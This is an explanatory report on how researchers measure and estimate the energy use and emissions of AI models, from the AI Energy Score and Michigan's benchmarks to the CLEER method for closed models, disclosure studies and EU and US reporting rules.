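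Some of these ratios look unreliable. The DeepSeek model has the same basic design and size as Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is listed on the AI Energy Score leaderboard at 1,720 Wh without reasoning, 34 times DeepSeek's figure with reasoning off. The two tests must have differed in some way not explained on the leaderboard, perhaps in the number of GPUs or the length of the answers. With 1,720 Wh as the baseline, reasoning would raise DeepSeek's energy use only about fourfold.

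Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan found a similar average increase by another method. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, they compared models reasoning about graduate-level science questions with models holding ordinary conversations. Reasoning took 25 times as much energy per reply, though the replies were only about ten times as long (6,988 tokens against 717). Long replies take up more of the GPU's memory, so it can handle fewer at once and uses more energy per token. Qwen3 32B, which can work either way, used 0.026 Wh in conversation and 0.61 Wh when reasoning, a 23-fold increase.

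The averages of 30 and 25 are close partly by chance. If the reasoning answers in the Hugging Face test were about as long as Michigan's, an increase of 300 to 800 times means the answers without reasoning had only about 9 to 23 tokens, and few chatbot replies are that short. For someone deciding whether to switch on reasoning in a chatbot, Michigan's factor of about 25 is the better guide, although part of it comes from the harder questions.

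### A test machine and a busy server

The AI Energy Score tests models on one query at a time, whereas commercial services process many together. A GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and with batching, one fetch serves every query in the batch. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objected that a fixed batch size of one doesn't reflect real services. The Michigan group later added that an underused GPU inflates the results. The AI Energy Score team uses a single setting to make the comparison fair.

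That defense works only if models keep the same ranking on a busy server, and sometimes they don't. The Michigan group tested two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, with 3.8 and 7 billion parameters. As the batches grew, the larger model began to use less energy than the smaller one. The smaller model needs three times as much memory for each conversation, so fewer conversations fit on the GPU. A buyer who compared the two by testing one query at a time could choose the one that uses more energy on a busy server.

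In a later study, *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) sent 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 and changed only how the server handled them. With standard software and one request at a time, each request used 0.12 Wh. Server software that batches requests as they arrive cut this to 0.0096 Wh, a 12.5-fold reduction. With requests spaced exactly half a second apart, the reported figure fell to 0.0011 Wh, about a hundredth of the original.

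The hundredfold saving is hard to believe. Delavande and colleagues say an idle GPU draws around 120 watts, which over the half second between requests comes to about 0.017 Wh, or 15 times the energy they report for a whole request. They may not have counted the energy used between requests. They also describe the starting point inconsistently, as using 16-bit numbers in one place and 32-bit numbers in another. This inconsistency affects the 12.5-fold saving too, though that saving doesn't depend on the half-second spacing.

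They also tested quantization, a common way to make models cheaper to run by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Lower precision cut the energy for processing a prompt by up to a factor of four in the larger models but barely reduced the energy for generating the answer. An 8-bit format often used two to three times as much energy as the 32-bit original because the GPU had to keep unpacking the compressed numbers. The Michigan group found that another 8-bit format used more energy in small batches and usually less in large ones.

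The Michigan tools measure the busy server directly. They include Zeus, a software library that reads GPU energy use, a benchmark, and a public leaderboard. The benchmark fills the server to its maximum batch size and measures energy only while it stays full. It can then be used to find the most energy-efficient settings at which the server still responds fast enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, generating text at a comfortable reading speed instead of the highest possible speed used 44% less energy.

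The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced the third version of the leaderboard in February. Chung and colleagues used the new data to compare 46 models in 1,858 configurations, and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. They also measured video, which the AI Energy Score leaves out. A single clip took between 7 and 322 Wh, and the highest figure is equivalent to about 15 phone charges.

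The earlier Michigan paper also tested the practice of using TDP in place of measured power, citing Luccioni's 2019 calculator and BLOOM study as examples. In the worst case, a small coding model answering queries, the estimate based on TDP was 4.1 times the measured energy use. The error for BLOOM's training was probably much smaller, because those GPUs ran near full capacity.

Energy measurements for models in the same family can differ widely. In August 2025 Luccioni ran OpenAI's new open models and several others on eight A100s. According to Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025), the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 used 17.37 Wh to write 100 tokens, or about 625 joules per token. Michigan's results for a Qwen3 model of the same size work out at roughly 0.09 joules per token, about 7,000 times less. Michigan used much newer GPUs, large batches and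 software designed for busy services. Batching and quantization could improve the Hugging Face figures, according to the post.

The AI Energy Score's setup is close to the inefficient end of the range for commercial services. Michigan's fully loaded server is close to the efficient end, since real traffic rises and falls and operators keep spare machines running. Michigan's results also include only the energy used by GPUs, not by the rest of the data center.

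### Closed models and the score

The AI Energy Score was meant to cover closed models too. A company can run the test privately on its own H100s, using a software package that keeps the model confidential, and upload only the logs. According to the launch announcement, a particular aim was to test the proprietary models that millions of people use every day.

Salesforce, a partner in the project, said at the launch that it would be the first developer to disclose such data. It named three of its model families, but two are on the leaderboard as models anyone can download. The third, TextBase-70B, is closed and used 1,722 Wh per 1,000 queries. Cohere, another partner, has only downloadable models on the leaderboard.

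As of the December 2025 update, the AI Energy Score leaderboard had no closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google appear on it only because they have also released open models, which anyone can submit. The Michigan tools don't let outsiders measure proprietary models in private data centers either, as Michigan Engineering's *AI energy use* (2026) acknowledges, though companies can use the tools on their own systems.

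## Estimating closed models and pressing for disclosure, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Luccioni's group could measure the energy use of open models fairly well, but most people used closed ones. That June, *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined how much developers disclosed and the numbers people quoted without real data.

Luccioni and her colleagues sorted 754 notable AI models, released between 2010 and early 2025, into three groups. For the first group, developers had published energy use or emissions directly. For the second, they had released the model or details of its training, so outsiders could make an estimate. For the third, they had disclosed nothing useful for an estimate. Before 2019, no developer published its own figures, and 17% of models allowed an outside estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and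 fell sharply as AI became more commercial. By the first quarter of 2025, most notable models were in the third group.

Luccioni and colleagues also checked which models people were using in May 2025, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens, and models with direct disclosure handled 2%. OpenRouter's traffic doesn't include people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, so the undisclosed share of all AI use was probably higher.

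### Where the popular numbers came from

Luccioni and colleagues traced the popular claim that a ChatGPT request takes about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, to a 2023 Reuters interview with John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company. Hennessy said that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". A researcher then took Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search, from a 2009 blog post, and multiplied it by ten. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI, and his remark may not have been about energy, since the Reuters article was about a "billion-dollar search problem".

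The claim spread anyway. Of 100 news articles found in a search for ChatGPT's energy consumption, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with Google, and only five called for caution or more transparency.

Luccioni and colleagues were equally critical of the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10%. It came from a 2021 report by BCG, the consulting firm whose data science arm had helped build CodeCarbon. BCG based it on experience with clients and did not publish the calculation. A later BCG report, commissioned by Google, repeated it.

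Their account of the "five cars" claim omits Google's correction of the original estimate. They explain how the press came to treat the figure as typical of AI training, and note that some recent models exceed it. Meta reported 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the "five cars" figure.

### A third of a watt-hour

Better energy figures for chatbots were appearing at about the same time. Adolf (2026) compares three of them in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, and all are close to a tenth of the old 3 Wh figure. But they measure different things, as Llopis-Garcia (2026) explains in a comparison of published methods, *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*.

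| Figure | Basis | Included | Left out or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: about 0.3 Wh for a GPT-4o query | Calculation from an assumed model size, chip use and reply length | Servers and data center overhead | Training and hardware manufacture |
| OpenAI: 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query | A sentence in a blog post by chief executive Sam Altman | Not stated | Method, type of query and boundary |
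| Google: 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text prompt | Measurements in Google's own data centers | AI chips, other server parts, idle machines and data center overhead | Training, images, video and the length of the prompts |

Google's figure is the most informative because the company published a breakdown: 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the rest of the server, 0.02 Wh for idle machines, and 0.02 Wh for cooling and power distribution. A test that measures only the chips, as the AI Energy Score does, would have missed about 40% of the total.

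A median is a poor guide to Google's total energy use, however, because some prompts use far more energy than the median one. In the chat data that Llopis-Garcia used, the average exchange had 1.6 times as many tokens as the median one. Reasoning widens the range further. A University of Rhode Island group led by Nidhal Jegham estimated that the same query to GPT-5 took 2.33 Wh at the lowest reasoning setting and 17.15 Wh at the highest.

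About a third of a watt-hour is a reasonable estimate of the energy used by a short text exchange in 2025, but not by a long reasoning task or an agent that works for an hour.

### How CLEER estimates a closed model

The Sustainable AI Group released its own estimates on 29 September 2026. Its method, Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range (CLEER), relies on how fast a closed model answers, which outsiders can observe.

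The team first tested more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran over 2,400 tests and processed more than 425 million tokens, according to the Sustainable AI Group. They varied the hardware, the number of queries in a batch and the way the model was split across chips, and recorded how speed and energy use changed.

They then matched each closed model to open models that perform similarly. Llopis-Garcia describes the match as the five nearest open models, from which the team works backwards to the batch size that would explain the closed model's speed. The batch size matters because all the queries in a batch share the server's power:

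energy per token = P / (B × r)

P is the server's power draw, B is the number of replies it is generating at once, and r is the speed of each reply in tokens per second. Suppose a server draws 6,000 watts and generates each reply at 50 tokens per second. With 20 replies in progress, it uses 6 joules per token. With 100, it would use 1.2 joules per token if power and speed stayed the same. In practice, both change with the number of replies in progress, so the team reads the energy use from the power curves it measured on open models.

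The last step is to report a range instead of a single number. Llopis-Garcia lists the combined upward uncertainty as 62%.

Gemini needs a separate method because it runs on Google's own chips, called TPUs, and outsiders have no tool to measure their energy use. The team starts from the chip energy that Google disclosed, which is a May 2025 median for a whole app rather than a measurement of any one model. They adjust it for each model's observed speed, the published power ratings of TPUs and assumptions about Google's setup. They repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a range. Small differences between Gemini and its competitors may reflect the different estimation methods more than the models.

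### What the estimates show

For the same task, one model could use more than 30 times as much energy as another. Top-tier models such as Anthropic's Opus used nearly four times as much on average as light ones such as Haiku. Price was an imperfect guide, though useful to a buyer with no other information, since the cheaper model had the higher energy estimate in only about one comparison in five.

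The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* compares models on "the same task" by assigning each one the same number of tokens, so its ranking reflects energy per token and ignores how much each model tends to write. If one model used twice as much energy per token as another but finished the task in a third of the tokens, it would use less energy overall, but the dashboard would rank it as worse.

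A typical agentic session, in which a model carries out a series of steps such as editing and testing code, used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy session used more than 100 times as much. This is partly because one instruction sets off many requests, and each request sends the whole session to the model again. Servers can cache most of that repeated text to save energy, but there is little agreement on how much this saves.

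Llopis-Garcia compared the method in the accounting paper with a similar one that Bistline and others published in August 2026. Bistline's energy estimate was 1.7 times as high for a short chat with a large model and seven times as high for one agentic coding request. Bistline's method assigns cached text the full energy rate for input, while Llopis-Garcia's assigns it a sixth of that rate. The direction of CLEER's agentic finding is secure, but the multiple of 27 is much less certain.

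The team also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. But newer models are usually more capable, and the comparison doesn't control for capability, so the technology may still be getting more efficient.

Coverage has also been a problem. Saporiti (2026) charted the data in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* a week after the launch and found Anthropic's models at the top. The newest models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, were missing.

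### An earlier attempt

CLEER grew out of *How Hungry is AI?*, in which Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) used public speed data to estimate the energy use of 30 open and closed models. They multiplied the time a query takes by its share of the server's power, then added data center overhead. They estimated that a short GPT-4o query used 0.42 Wh and that the most energy-intensive models used more than 29 Wh for a long prompt.

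The weak point was the batch size, which Jegham and colleagues set at 8 for every model because it was the middle of a range, 4 to 16, that seemed consistent with the speed of commercial services. In their formula, a batch of 16 would halve the estimate and a batch of 4 would double it. They also had to guess the hardware, and put every flagship model of unknown size in their largest class, with eight GPUs.

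CLEER improves on the fixed batch size by inferring one for each model from measurements. It isn't an independent check on the earlier results, because Jegham is the lead author of the CLEER report. Jegham also runs the firm's model testing, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Nidhal Jegham*.

### Can anyone check it?

CLEER assumes that a closed model works much like an open one running at the same speed, and nobody outside the companies can check that match. If a company has sped up its model with a technique the tested models lack, CLEER would probably interpret the extra speed as a smaller batch and overestimate the energy. It could underestimate the energy if the closed model's design is unusually inefficient.

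The Sustainable AI Group says it calibrated its estimates against the few disclosures that exist, so agreement with OpenAI's and Google's published figures wouldn't independently confirm them. A better test would be for a company to run CLEER on a model whose energy use it has metered, and publish both the estimate and the measurement.

The firm also has a commercial interest as an adviser, and developed the method with three companies, Etsy, Hg and Sovos. It has released data, code and documentation, but the public data give energy per session. Companies have to contact the firm for figures per token, which are the most useful for accounting. Llopis-Garcia, who points out this gap, also has a commercial interest as a founder of a company that sells competing software.

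In Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), Gamazaychikov says companies that think the numbers are wrong can prove it with data. The firm says it will replace its estimates with any trustworthy figures they publish. The offer is fair, but it would probably lead to mainly downward corrections, since companies can stay silent when their estimates are too low.

### The gas-power default

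The conversion from energy to emissions is easier to examine. By default, the dashboard assumes that a data center runs on its own gas plant, which emits 640 g of CO2eq per kWh, but users can change this assumption.

At that rate, Google's 0.24 Wh prompt would emit about 0.15 g of CO2eq. Google reports 0.03 g, a fifth as much, even though its figure includes some emissions from making the hardware. Google uses market-based accounting, which gives a company credit for clean electricity it buys under contract, even if its data centers draw power from a dirtier grid. Luccioni and colleagues want the rules to require location-based accounting, which uses the carbon intensity of the local grid.

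The dashboard also assumes a PUE of 1.45, the US average, while Google reports 1.09. Under the firm's full set of overhead assumptions, the 0.14 Wh used by Google's chips would become about 0.33 Wh for the whole data center and produce 0.21 g of emissions, seven times Google's emissions figure.

A carbon intensity of 640 g/kWh is well above the US average of 369 g/kWh, but closer to that of the electricity large data centers use. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied 403 of the largest and found a carbon intensity 52% above the national average, or about 560 g/kWh. On-site gas power may also become more common. In *How AI is powered* (2026), Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, though developers may never build some of it.

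The dashboard's default is therefore plausible for some new sites, somewhat high for the large American data centers of 2024 and 2025, and a poor fit for cleaner grids. Llopis-Garcia estimates that switching from the grid in northern Virginia to on-site gas doubles the footprint of a mid-sized model. Quoting the default emissions without mentioning the gas assumption would be the kind of mistake that *Misinformation by Omission* describes.

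### How much does AI matter to the climate?

Some researchers think AI's total emissions are too small to worry about. In *Watts and Bots* (2025), Anthony Harding and Juan Moreno-Cruz estimated that AI adoption would add about 896,000 tons of CO2 a year in the United States, or 0.02% of national emissions. They based this on how much AI might raise production in each industry and how much energy the extra production would take.

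That differs from the electricity that data centers use to run AI. As Jegham and colleagues note, the approach leaves out infrastructure and the differences between models. Its result is 28 petajoules a year, or 7.8 TWh. The International Energy Agency, as cited by Llopis-Garcia, expects AI-focused data centers worldwide to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025.

Guidi and colleagues attribute more than 52 million tons of CO2 a year to large US data centers, about 1.1% of national emissions and 58 times the *Watts and Bots* estimate. Their total includes non-AI computing, so AI's share is smaller. AI is still a minor source of US emissions on these numbers, but the 0.02% in *Watts and Bots* looks far too low for AI's whole footprint.

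In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Kate Crawford argue that more efficient AI may not lower emissions. They draw on Jevons' paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. Similarly, cheaper AI can lead people to use it more and companies to add it to more products. Luccioni and her coauthors also criticise studies that count only direct effects, such as data center electricity, and ignore how AI changes what people buy and do.

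Whether efficiency backfires in this way depends on how strongly demand responds. If the energy per query halves and people send 50% more queries, total energy use still falls by a quarter. It rises only if queries more than double. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue conceptually and don't estimate this response. AI use has grown enormously, but new abilities, investment and marketing have all contributed, so the growth alone can't show how much of it efficiency caused.

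CLEER's agentic figures show how a change in use can outweigh an efficiency gain. If energy per token fell by 90% but a user replaced each typical chat with a typical agentic session, energy use would still be 2.7 times as high as before. The session might do far more useful work, though, which neither figure measures.

### Company accounts and disclosure rules

Companies that report their emissions are supposed to include those from services they buy, and AI is increasingly one of them. Many either leave AI out or multiply what they spent on it by the computer services industry's average emissions per unit of spending. Llopis-Garcia found that this method gives estimates 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as a calculation based on tokens. The spending method also can't show whether switching to a smaller model changed emissions.

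Luccioni's work has had some documented influence among specialists. Llopis-Garcia cites it from the 2019 calculator onwards, and uses the Sustainable AI Group's estimates to justify leaving out data storage, network traffic and hardware disposal, which together add less than 1%. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov were also in the expert group for Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a report funded by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify. These examples don't show that large companies have changed their accounts, or that any AI developer has disclosed more because of CLEER.

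The link to legislation is weaker, since the EU AI Act dates from 2024 and neither *Misinformation by Omission* nor CLEER can have influenced it. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must make this available to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but do not have to share it with customers or the public. Llopis-Garcia reads the duty as applying mainly to training, though the wording is ambiguous. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

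In April 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI, and on a possible label. The label resembles the AI Energy Score, but that doesn't show that the Score influenced it. Under revised EU reporting standards, the largest companies will also be asked to report, where applicable, emissions from the cloud and data center services they buy, starting with the 2027 financial year.

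On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centers rated at 1 MW or above, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency would then have figures from about 1,400 respondents instead of estimates. The proposal has no documented connection to Luccioni's research, and figures for whole facilities would not show how much energy any single model uses.
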